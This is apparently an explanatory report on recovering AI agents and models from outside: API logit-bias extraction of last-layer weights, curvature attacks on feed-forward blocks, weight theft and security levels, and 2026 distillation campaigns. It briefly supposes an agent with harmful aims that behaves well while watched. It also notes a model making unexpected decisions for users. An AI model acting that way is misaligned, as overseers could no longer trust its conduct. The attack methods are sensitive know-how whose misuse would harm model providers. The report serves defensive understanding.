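# Reverse engineering AI agents: what can be recovered today and whether the methods would work on AGI-scale systems

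## What an AI agent consists of and what recovering it would mean

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished product works by studying it without its designers' plans. Engineers do it to rivals' hardware, and security analysts do it to malicious software. With artificial intelligence, even the designers don't have full plans. A company that builds a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) chooses the design and the training data. The training process then sets the billions or trillions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and nobody writes down what each number is for.

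Two groups are trying to fill that gap. Outsiders query a commercial system and reconstruct its hidden parts or abilities from the responses, which is called extraction. People who have the model's weights try to understand them directly, which is called interpretability. Both groups now care most about agents. An agent is a model running in a loop in which it acts through tools, sees the results and decides what to do next. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an agent is more than the language model it uses as its reasoning engine, so explaining the model alone may leave much of the agent unexplained.

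### The four parts of an agent

*From Service Access to Capability Theft* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as $A = (M, H, T, E)$, where $M$ is a model, $H$ a harness, $T$ a set of tools and $E$ an environment. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that supplies its instructions and memory and runs the loop.

Suppose a shop's invoices come out too low because a function that adds up prices skips the first item on the list. The shop's programmer describes the problem to a coding agent in one sentence. The harness places that sentence beneath a long block of instructions that the programmer never sees, adds descriptions of the available tools, and passes the whole text to the model. The model responds with more text, in this case a request to search the files for the word "total". The harness detects the request and runs the search tool on the environment, here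 the shop's code and the computer it is stored on. Then it appends the result to the text and calls the model again. After several rounds, the agent has found the function, changed a 1 to a 0, run the tests and reported back. The full record of messages, actions and results is the agent's trajectory.

The internals of an agent are everything that produces its behaviour and is hidden from its users. In the example, the harness and the tools contain the instructions, the notes the agent keeps between sessions and the exact wording of the tool descriptions. These are mostly text that anyone with access could read. The model's internals are numbers. The environment is the least hidden part, because it is the programmer's own code.

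Aims are harder to locate, because no file records whether this agent is trying to make the invoices correct or only to make the tests pass. Whatever aim it has must come from the interaction between the model's weights and the text in its context.

How much each part matters varies a good deal. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored nearly the same on the coding benchmark DeepSWE in Moonshot's own harness (67.5) as in a different one (67.3), according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. But the launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), warns that K3's output may become highly unstable if a harness doesn't return the model's earlier reasoning to it at each turn.

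### From text to activations to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network made of layers. The model first cuts its text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and uses a table to convert each token into a list of numbers. In K3 each list is 7,168 numbers long. The lists then pass through the layers (93 in K3). Every layer has an attention step, which lets each position in the text collect information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately.

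In a standard transformer neither step overwrites the list. It computes an adjustment and adds it on, which *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) puts in one line:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list going into step $\ell$, and $f_\ell(h_\ell)$ is what that step computes from it. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last step, it equals the original list plus the contribution of every step, so researchers can split the sum to study what each step added.

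The numbers in the lookup table and inside each $f_\ell$ are the weights, also called parameters. Training sets them, and they are the same for every input. The running totals and everything else the network computes along the way are activations, which exist only while the model processes a particular text. K3 produces about 667,000 activations for every token it reads, counting just one running total per layer.

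To choose the next token, the model multiplies the final list by one more block of weights and gets a score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. K3's vocabulary holds about 160,000 tokens, so it produces about 160,000 logits at a time. A formula called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

When the coding agent rewrites the faulty line, the logit for "0" must be higher than the logit for "1" at one position. A lead of 2 makes "0" about seven times as likely as "1". The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. With K3's dimensions, that last block has about 1.15 billion weights, or about 0.04% of the model.

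K3 also departs from the standard picture in two ways that affect reverse engineering. First, its feed-forward steps consist mostly of 896 sub-networks, or experts, and the model routes each token to only 16 of them, plus two that every token uses. Of its 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion are active for any one token. Second, K3 doesn't keep a plain running total of layer outputs. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that each layer learns to draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, whereas the standard design adds them all with equal weight. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes a layer's input as a weighted average of earlier outputs, with the weights set by a softmax. K3 groups its layers into eight blocks, so even the deepest layers draw on at most nine sources, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes. An analyst can still split such an average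 into its contributions, but the shares change from token to token, and tools that assume a simple sum would probably need reworking.

### Outsiders and insiders

What someone can recover depends first on what they can access. Lyu and colleagues describe the typical outsider as an ordinary paying customer, who can submit tasks and collect whatever the service displays, such as tool calls, intermediate files, test results and the finished work. The customer can't access the weights, the hidden instructions, the private memory or the model's internal reasoning. Our programmer sees the search for "total" and the changed line, but not any instruction that told the agent to run the tests before finishing.

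An insider is someone who holds the model's weights. Insiders used to be the developer's staff or a successful thief, but anyone with enough disk space can now hold the weights of an open-weight model. Moonshot published K3's full weights on 27 July 2026, as Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, and the download is 1.56 terabytes according to Willison (2026). To run the model, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. With that hardware, an insider can record any activation, change it and see how the output changes.

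A model's weights don't reveal the whole agent. If a company builds a product on K3 with its own secret instructions and tools, anyone who has downloaded K3 can inspect the model but not those instructions and tools.

### Three things "recovered" can mean

Someone who claims to have recovered an agent might have a copy that behaves like it, a copy of its parts, or an explanation of how the parts work. Having one of these does not give you the others, though people confuse them.

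Lyu and colleagues showed that copying some of an agent's parts can fail to reproduce its behaviour. Their stronger agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, equipped with "skills", which are written procedures and scripts for particular kinds of task. It passed 80.44% of the test tasks. A weaker agent, built on a much smaller open model, passed 30.64% with the same skills. The stronger model had been filling in steps that the skills did not specify, such as checking intermediate results and recovering from errors.

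The reverse also holds. By watching how the stronger agent worked and rewriting the skills to suit the weaker one, the same team recovered over 80% of the stronger agent's advantage without changing any model weights. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, also aims to copy behaviour. But the researchers define an agent's capability as its expected success rate on a family of tasks, with an automatic checker marking each attempt as a pass or a fail. Two agents with equal scores can still fail on different tasks, or act quite differently in ways the checker doesn't examine.

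Open-weight models show that people can have an exact copy of a model without understanding it. Anyone who downloads K3 has the exact model, but it consists of 2.8 trillion unlabelled numbers. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations that represent recognisable concepts. Even Moonshot, K3's developer, has rather indirect knowledge of the model. It warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasised long, hard tasks, and advises users to write firmer limits into their instructions. That explanation may well be right, but it covers how the habit arose and doesn't identify what in the weights produces it.

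Researchers can also explain part of how a model works without being able to copy it. The published formulas for K3's layers specify exactly how information moves between them, but nobody could rebuild K3 from those formulas. Only complete reverse engineering, meaning an explanation precise enough to predict and rebuild the whole network's behaviour, would also produce a working copy. Nobody has such an explanation for any large language model.

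### How near present systems are to AGI scale

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. In this report, an AGI-scale system is one that performs at or above expert human level in most cognitive work, is built on very large models, and can act on its own for long periods.

Present systems are plausibly already AGI-scale in size. Moonshot's K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model known at its release. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max-Preview has 2.4 trillion, and DeepSeek's largest open model has 1.6 trillion. Larger models may exist, since Moonshot rated K3 behind two proprietary models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose developers don't publish their sizes.

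The usual measure of autonomy comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long it can keep running. In one example of a long run, K3 worked alone for 48 hours to design a small chip, which it checked in simulation. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the time horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

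METR has since added longer tasks, with results published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, models would be able to finish tasks of about ten weeks by late 2027. But most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates, and the trend covers only tasks with a checkable answer.

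Models do less well on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

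Figures from inside the companies are lower still. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% reliability on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure to account for vague or impossible requests.

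Much of the gap between "a week" and "16 minutes" comes from the different success rates required. At a success rate close to 50%, OpenAI's figure is a few hours, still less than a tenth of a work week. Some of the remaining gap is real, since everyday work is messier than a benchmark. Some of it arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and they are slower than a company's own staff. So present agents are near AGI scale on long software tasks with a clear test of success, but short of it on judgment and reliability.

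### What could go wrong

Two catastrophic risks make this subject important. One is that someone copies a dangerous system without its safeguards. On an 80-task coding benchmark that Moonshot ran, which included some cybersecurity work, Claude Fable 5 refused one task and hit a "fallback" on 13 more, while a cyber guard intervened on 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks. Safeguards like these can run in the provider's service, outside the weights, in which case a copy of the model doesn't include them. Refusals trained into the weights are copied with the model, but anyone who has the weights can weaken them with further training. This hardly matters for a model that fixes invoices, but if a model could help a small group make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, a single unguarded copy might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

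The other risk is a system with harmful aims that nobody can read. According to Zhu and colleagues, how agents break down goals and set priorities remains largely unobservable. The programmer with the faulty invoices does not need to see any of that, because she can check the one character that changed. She could not check a week's worth of new code in the same way, and an agent with harmful aims could behave well for as long as it expected someone to look, so its trajectory would resemble that of an honest agent. Telling the two apart would take an explanation of what goes on inside the agent. Copying the agent would not provide one, since the copy is exactly as hard to read as the original.

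## Recovering the last layer of a commercial model through its interface

The programmer with the faulty invoices sees only her agent's text and actions. Developers who build products on a commercial model sometimes get a little more, because they call it through an API, a programming interface that can return numbers as well as words. In early 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used those numbers to recover the weights in the last layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). They were the first to extract precise values from a deployed transformer, but they recovered only one layer of each model and saw no obvious way to reach the next.

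### Why the outputs give away the width

The last layer turns the model's final list of numbers into logits. Call that list $h$ and its length $d$, which is the model's width. If the vocabulary has $v$ tokens, the logits are

$$z = W h$$

where $W$ is a matrix with $v$ rows and $d$ columns. The vocabulary is always much larger than the width. So although the model puts out $v$ numbers, only $d$ of them can vary freely, and the rest follow from those.

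Now send the model $n$ different prompts and set the resulting lists of logits side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q$. Each column is $W$ times some hidden list, so

$$Q = W H$$

where the columns of $H$ are the $n$ hidden lists. The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that you can't build by adding up multiples of the others. A product never has a higher rank than either of its factors, so the rank of $Q$ is at most $d$, and with more than $d$ reasonably varied prompts it is exactly $d$. Someone who keeps sending prompts will find that, after the first $d$, every new output is a mixture of the old ones. Counting how many it took gives the width.

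Computers round their numbers, so real outputs are never perfect mixtures. The singular value decomposition, a standard tool that writes $Q$ as $U \Sigma V^\top$, can handle this. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, called singular values, measure how strongly each independent pattern is present in $Q$. Without rounding, exactly $d$ of them would be above zero. With rounding, the others are tiny instead of zero, and one looks for the place where the values suddenly drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at position 2,047. Their only significant error was on GPT-2 Small, where they got 757 and the official width is 768, because the model uses only 757 directions at its normal precision.

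### A toy model with four tokens

Suppose a model knows only the tokens "yes", "no", "maybe" and "stop", and has a width of two. Its last layer is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with one row per token. Three prompts produce the hidden lists $(2, 1)$, $(1, 3)$ and $(3, -1)$. An outsider sees neither $W$ nor these lists, only the logits:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 3 \\ 1 & 3 & -1 \\ 3 & 4 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 & 7 \end{pmatrix}$$

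The third column is twice the first minus the second, so the rank is two. The singular values are about 9.05, 5.58 and 0, which gives the same answer.

What about $W$ itself? The outsider could take the first two columns of $Q$ as a guess at the matrix:

$$\tilde{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Combined with the hidden lists $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, this guess reproduces all three outputs perfectly. It is also wrong. The guess equals $WG$, where $G$ is the invertible matrix whose columns are the first two true hidden lists, and for any invertible $G$

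$$(W G)(G^{-1} h) = W h.$$

The two copies of $G$ cancel before anything reaches the outsider.

The guess still shows how the tokens' scores are related. In both matrices, the "maybe" row is the sum of the "yes" and "no" rows, so the outsider has learned that the score for "maybe" will always be the sum of the other two. Relations like this hold for any choice of $G$, but the individual weights change with $G$.

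Carlini and colleagues proved that, for real transformers, no amount of querying can completely remove the ambiguity. They showed that you can rotate the last layer and adjust all the earlier layers to compensate, which produces a model with different weights but identical outputs. You therefore can't determine from the outputs alone which of the two models you are querying.

### From the toy to OpenAI's API

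The toy example assumes that the outsider sees every logit, but no commercial API offered that. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a "logit bias" to chosen tokens, for example, to block an unwanted word.

Together the two features exposed everything. Suppose $R$ is the likeliest token and a customer adds a bias $B$ to some other token $i$, large enough to lift it into the top five. The API then returns

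$$y_i = z_i + B - \log S, \qquad y_R = z_R - \log S,$$

where $S$ is the sum at the bottom of the softmax formula. The customer doesn't know $S$, but it drops out on subtraction:

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$

Each call reveals four tokens' logits relative to $R$, and repeating it across the vocabulary gives the whole list. (Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them changes no probability.)

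OpenAI gave permission for the experiments in advance and confirmed the widths afterwards. The costs were as follows.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the full last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

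After the researchers aligned the recovered weights for Ada and Babbage with the true ones using the best-fitting $G$, the two sets differed by less than 0.0007 on average. They did not run the full attack on the newer models because they wanted to keep those weights secure. At OpenAI's request, they also did not publish the width of GPT-3.5-turbo.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness independently and did publish an estimate of the model's width, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and 4,650th. Widths are usually powers of two, and corrupted outputs can only raise the count, so they guessed 4,096. They also guessed that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models of that width do.

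I would not put much weight on that second step for today's models, because width has become a poor guide to size.

 Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 both have a width of 7,168, yet K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters.

### What providers changed

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, an OpenAI customer dated the company's change to 3 March 2024 and reported that a bias still affected which token the model picked but no longer changed the returned log probabilities. The subtraction above therefore no longer works, because a customer can't use a bias to make the API return the log probability of any token they choose.

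This defense doesn't close the leak completely. If a customer can still add a bias and see which token the model outputs, the smallest bias that makes token $i$ overtake token $R$ equals the gap between their logits. Finding that bias takes repeated guesses, and the best version that Carlini and colleagues built needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query for the original attack. Finlayson and colleagues put the cost of a basic version at about $16,000 for a model like GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with about $500 when log probabilities were available. They knew of no method that works once a provider removes logit bias altogether, but OpenAI still documents the feature on its help pages.

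A provider could also hide the model's true width. Carlini and colleagues showed how to do this by adding random dimensions to the last layer, with values too small to affect the model's answers. They used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

None of these defences depends on how large or capable the model is. An attacker needs as many logits as the vocabulary size times the width, so K3 would be no harder to attack than K2. The greater obstacle with agents is that a finished product usually shows customers only text and actions, and doesn't give them log probabilities or let them set a bias.

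### What researchers have recovered since

Later work has narrowed the ambiguity in the last layer, at least for tiny models. Nearly all language models rescale the final hidden list to a fixed length just before the last layer. Lists of equal length lie on a sphere, and multiplying them by the last layer's matrix stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid. Working out the ellipsoid's exact shape reveals how the matrix stretches space. A rotation remains unknown, because rotating the sphere before stretching it produces the same ellipsoid.

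Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, did this for a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. For a model of width $d$, determining the ellipse takes roughly $d^2/2$ outputs, and fitting it takes time proportional to $d^6$. They estimated that the outputs alone would cost over $150,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters, whose ellipse would then take thousands of years to fit on their 64 processors. K2 is 112 times as wide as their test model, so at this rate fitting its ellipse would take about two trillion times as much computation. Better algorithms would reduce this. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) gives a lower exponent for the best known method, but still describes the computation required as high in practice.

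Each model has its own ellipse, so someone who knows it can check whether a set of log probabilities came from that model. An auditor could use this to catch a provider that quietly swapped one model for another. The check works only if the provider returns log probabilities, and by late 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that did, for a handful of models.

Other methods recover facts about a model rather than its weights. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows how to identify a model's number format from a single API call. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 computed their logits in 32-bit numbers, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a coarser 16-bit format.

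A model's parameter count is harder to determine. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates it from how many obscure facts the model can recall, on the theory that facts take up room in the weights. Its estimates for four versions of Kimi K2, all with a trillion parameters, ranged from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion. The method is accurate enough to tell a huge model from a small one, but it doesn't recover any weights.

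### How much of the model the last layer is

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base* lists a width of 7,168, a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens and a trillion parameters in total. The last layer therefore has

$$160{,}000 \times 7{,}168 \approx 1.15 \text{ billion}$$

weights, the same number as in K3. In the smaller K2 that is 0.11% of the model, or about one weight in 870.

Nearly all the remaining weights are in K2's experts. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or about 44 million weights. With 384 experts in each of 60 layers, that comes to roughly a trillion weights. To recover K2 from outside, someone would have to work back through the last layer and then through about 23,000 experts, each of which is active only for the tokens the model routes to it.

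Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the last layer on its own. They left open whether attacks like theirs threaten developers more than distillation does.

### Small networks that researchers have recovered whole

Much simpler networks can be recovered completely from queries. The classic targets use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The graph of such a network's output is therefore made of straight pieces joined at kinks, and each kink marks an input at which one hidden unit switches on or off.

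Take a network with a single unit:

$$f(x) = 3 \cdot \max(2x - 4,\ 0)$$

The output is flat until $x = 2$ and then rises with a slope of 6. An outsider who tries enough inputs will find both numbers. In a larger network, the change in slope across a kink gives the direction of the hidden unit's weights. After finding all the units in the first layer, the outsider can account for their effect and start on the second layer.

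Here too, some details can't be recovered. The formula $6 \cdot \max(x - 2, 0)$ gives exactly the same outputs as the one above, so nobody can tell whether the inner weight was 2 or 1. The order of the units within a layer is also arbitrary. Neither ambiguity matters if you only want a working copy. The sign is a bigger problem, because the change in slope looks the same whichever side of the kink the unit is active on, and a wrong choice leads to errors in recovering the layers that follow.

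Early methods tried combinations of signs, which takes exponentially longer as a layer gets wider. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) recounts how Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced that search with a much faster one. They extracted a network of 1.2 million parameters, but K2 is more than 800,000 times larger.

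### Why the method stops short of large transformers

The kink-hunting method faces other obstacles besides size. It depends on changing the input by tiny amounts, but a language model takes tokens, which can only be swapped for other tokens. Large transformers also use smooth activation functions, which have no kinks to find.

Two papers from August 2026 handle smooth units by measuring curvature. A smooth unit has a gentle bend where a ReLU unit has a kink, and the direction of the bend again reveals the direction of the weights. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, used 8,193 queries to recover most of the weight directions in a feed-forward block of a small image model. They then fitted the remaining weights and replaced the original block with their copy. The resulting model gave the same top answer as the original on over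 92% of images.

Shi and Fu targeted the type of block that current language models, including K2, use. These blocks apply two sets of weights to the same input and multiply the results together, so a unit's bend mixes the two sets. Shi and Fu separated them by comparing the block's response to an input $x$ with its response to $-x$. They recovered blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with median errors well below 1%, although for Qwen and Llama they worked with only part of each block's inputs or outputs.

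Both papers assume that the attacker can feed any numbers directly into the block and read its output. An API customer can do neither, because the earlier parts of the model shape the block's input and the later parts transform its output. Shi and Fu say that recovering an inner block's responses from the model's final outputs is an unsolved problem. The ambiguity in the last layer makes this harder, because an outsider who has recovered $WG$ sees the hidden lists only in scrambled form. For attention, the other half of each layer, *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) offers some theory in a simplified setting, but it has no immediate practical consequences.

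Recovery also depends on numerical precision, because measuring a bend means subtracting nearly equal numbers, and rounding can erase the difference. When Shi and Fu ran their target blocks in the number formats that real models use, the median error rose to between 0.3% and 4.6%, and they never recovered every stored weight exactly. Rounding is not a reliable defence, however. Hasan and Vassilev found that it sharply reduced their recovery, but taking larger steps between inputs restored most of it.

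Precision is lowest when an interface returns only the top-scoring answer, which is close to what an agent's user sees. Researchers can extract ReLU networks even from such an interface, but *Normal Alignment* (2026), which improves the technique, still tests it on images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels.

The basic form of Shi and Fu's method also needs $4d^2$ queries for each point at which it measures the curvature, or about 206 million at K2's width. One such measurement for each of K2's experts would take nearly five trillion queries, and the method needs several per block. This is a rough extrapolation, and there are variants that need fewer queries, but it also assumes the attacker has the direct access that nobody has.

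Depth may be the hardest problem, because errors in one layer carry over into the next. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) examines attackers who have the physical advantage of measuring a chip's power use while it runs a network. The number of measurements they needed seemed to grow exponentially with the number of layers. The attack was already difficult on ResNet-18, an image network with 21 layers by the paper's count, compared with 61 in K2. With realistic noise, it failed at ResNet-18's first layer.

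### Stealing the file instead

Copying the weight file avoids all of these problems. K3's 1.56 terabytes would cross a one-gigabit connection in about three and a half hours, and the copy would be exact, with no unknown rotation or rounding error. Theft is also more dangerous, because a stolen model works in full without the safeguards in the provider's service, whereas a recovered last layer can't do anything by itself. RAND, an American research organisation, warned in 2024 that a thief would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the weights.

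That warning comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues that defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. The levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, puts the number of distinct ways to attack the weights at 38 in its summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*.

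Security Level 5 (SL5), the top level, remains a goal. Nevo proposed a national programme to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which defines SL5 as security that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber powers. An AGI-scale system is the kind of target for which a state would mount such an operation, and the standard is so new that it would be unwise to assume any developer already meets it.

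The know-how behind a model is harder to guard than its weights because it is scattered across code, documents and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to this know-how and lists 44 ways to attack it. Some insights can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. They wouldn't give a rival the model, but they could help it train its own.

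## Copying a model's or agent's abilities from records of its work

A rival can also copy a model's abilities from its answers, without access to the developer's computers. Each answer is an example of how to do a task, and the rival can train another model on it. Developers routinely use this method, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. In 2026, American companies accused Chinese rivals of using millions of answers to distil their models without permission. Researchers then showed that a weak agent could learn from a single recording how a strong agent does a particular kind of task.

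### How one model learns from another

Researchers call the model that produces the examples the teacher, and the model that learns from them the student. The student's developer gives the teacher a large set of tasks, stores the responses and usually discards the bad ones. The student then reads each task followed by the teacher's response. At every position, the training software checks how probable the student considered the token that the teacher actually wrote. For a task $x$ and a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the student's error is

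$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the teacher repaired the faulty invoice function by writing "0", and the student gave "0" a probability of 0.1. That token adds 2.3 to the error. Training adjusts the student's weights to raise the logit for "0" relative to the logits for other tokens. If the probability reaches 0.6, the token adds only 0.5. After many millions of such adjustments, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, at least on tasks like those in the records.

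The formula uses only the teacher's text, so the student can have fewer layers, a different width and a different vocabulary. The student's developer learns nothing about the teacher's weights.

### Why a record of the work teaches more than the answer

The agent that repaired the invoices changed one character. A student that sees only the complaint and the corrected file might learn a useless rule, such as changing 1 to 0 whenever a total looks wrong. The agent's trajectory also shows it searching for "total", reading the faulty function and running a test at the end. Each of these steps is easier to learn than how to get from the complaint to the repair directly, and the student can reuse them on other faults. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes to itself while working, adds an explanation of the steps. It might show that the agent first suspected the tax rate and then ruled it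 out.

Providers often hide reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that this is because the traces can contain information missing from the final answer. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic considers transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data a distiller can get.

OpenAI tested how much a student model gains from a teacher model's hidden reasoning. It trained two versions of one pretrained student on the teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One version was trained on the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other on what users normally see: final responses, tool interactions and summaries of the reasoning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the version with the exact reasoning usually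 did better at first. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. After that, the version with the exact reasoning did better only at the largest computing budget OpenAI tested, and the other version did better at smaller budgets.

Access to hidden reasoning therefore seems to give a student model a head start, but a rival without it could make up much of the difference through practice. This is a problem for providers because they can't hide the rest of the record from customers who need to check an agent's work.

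### The campaigns of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude by generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That is an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
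| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

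DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, but it used Claude in more varied ways. Some prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and such grades can be used to train a student model with reinforcement learning. Others asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. This text can be good training material even if it doesn't match how Claude produced the answer.

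Each of these prompts would look ordinary on its own. Anthropic's example is a request for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses and request metadata and named the laboratories with "high confidence", but its post does not reproduce the records.

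The post also doesn't measure how much any finished model gained. Anthropic argues that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation helps China's AI industry stay closer behind America's. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more cautious. It described Claude as an unusually valuable teacher model for agentic behaviour, but predicted that this advantage would shrink within months as other models caught up.

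OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. It began in early July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that matched an extraction pattern. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and had stopped it by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot, but couldn't tell whether a single actor had run the whole campaign.

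*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for that attribution. OpenAI also didn't disclose how many attempts succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation. The requests of 24 and 25 July almost certainly came too late to help train K3, because Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July.

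After the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned of industrial-scale distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports. The ministry is right about the technique, which Anthropic also describes as widespread and legitimate, but the dispute is about distilling models without permission and through fake accounts.

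Hidden reasoning was less well protected than providers had assumed. In August 2026, independent researchers reported recovering it from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models.

### How well the defences work

Anthropic announced on 12 October that distillers were getting 90 to 99% less of Claude's reasoning than before. It had restricted how reasoning data moves between accounts, added a classifier that blocks extraction attempts, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. The classifier flags fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also named Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, as a distiller. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

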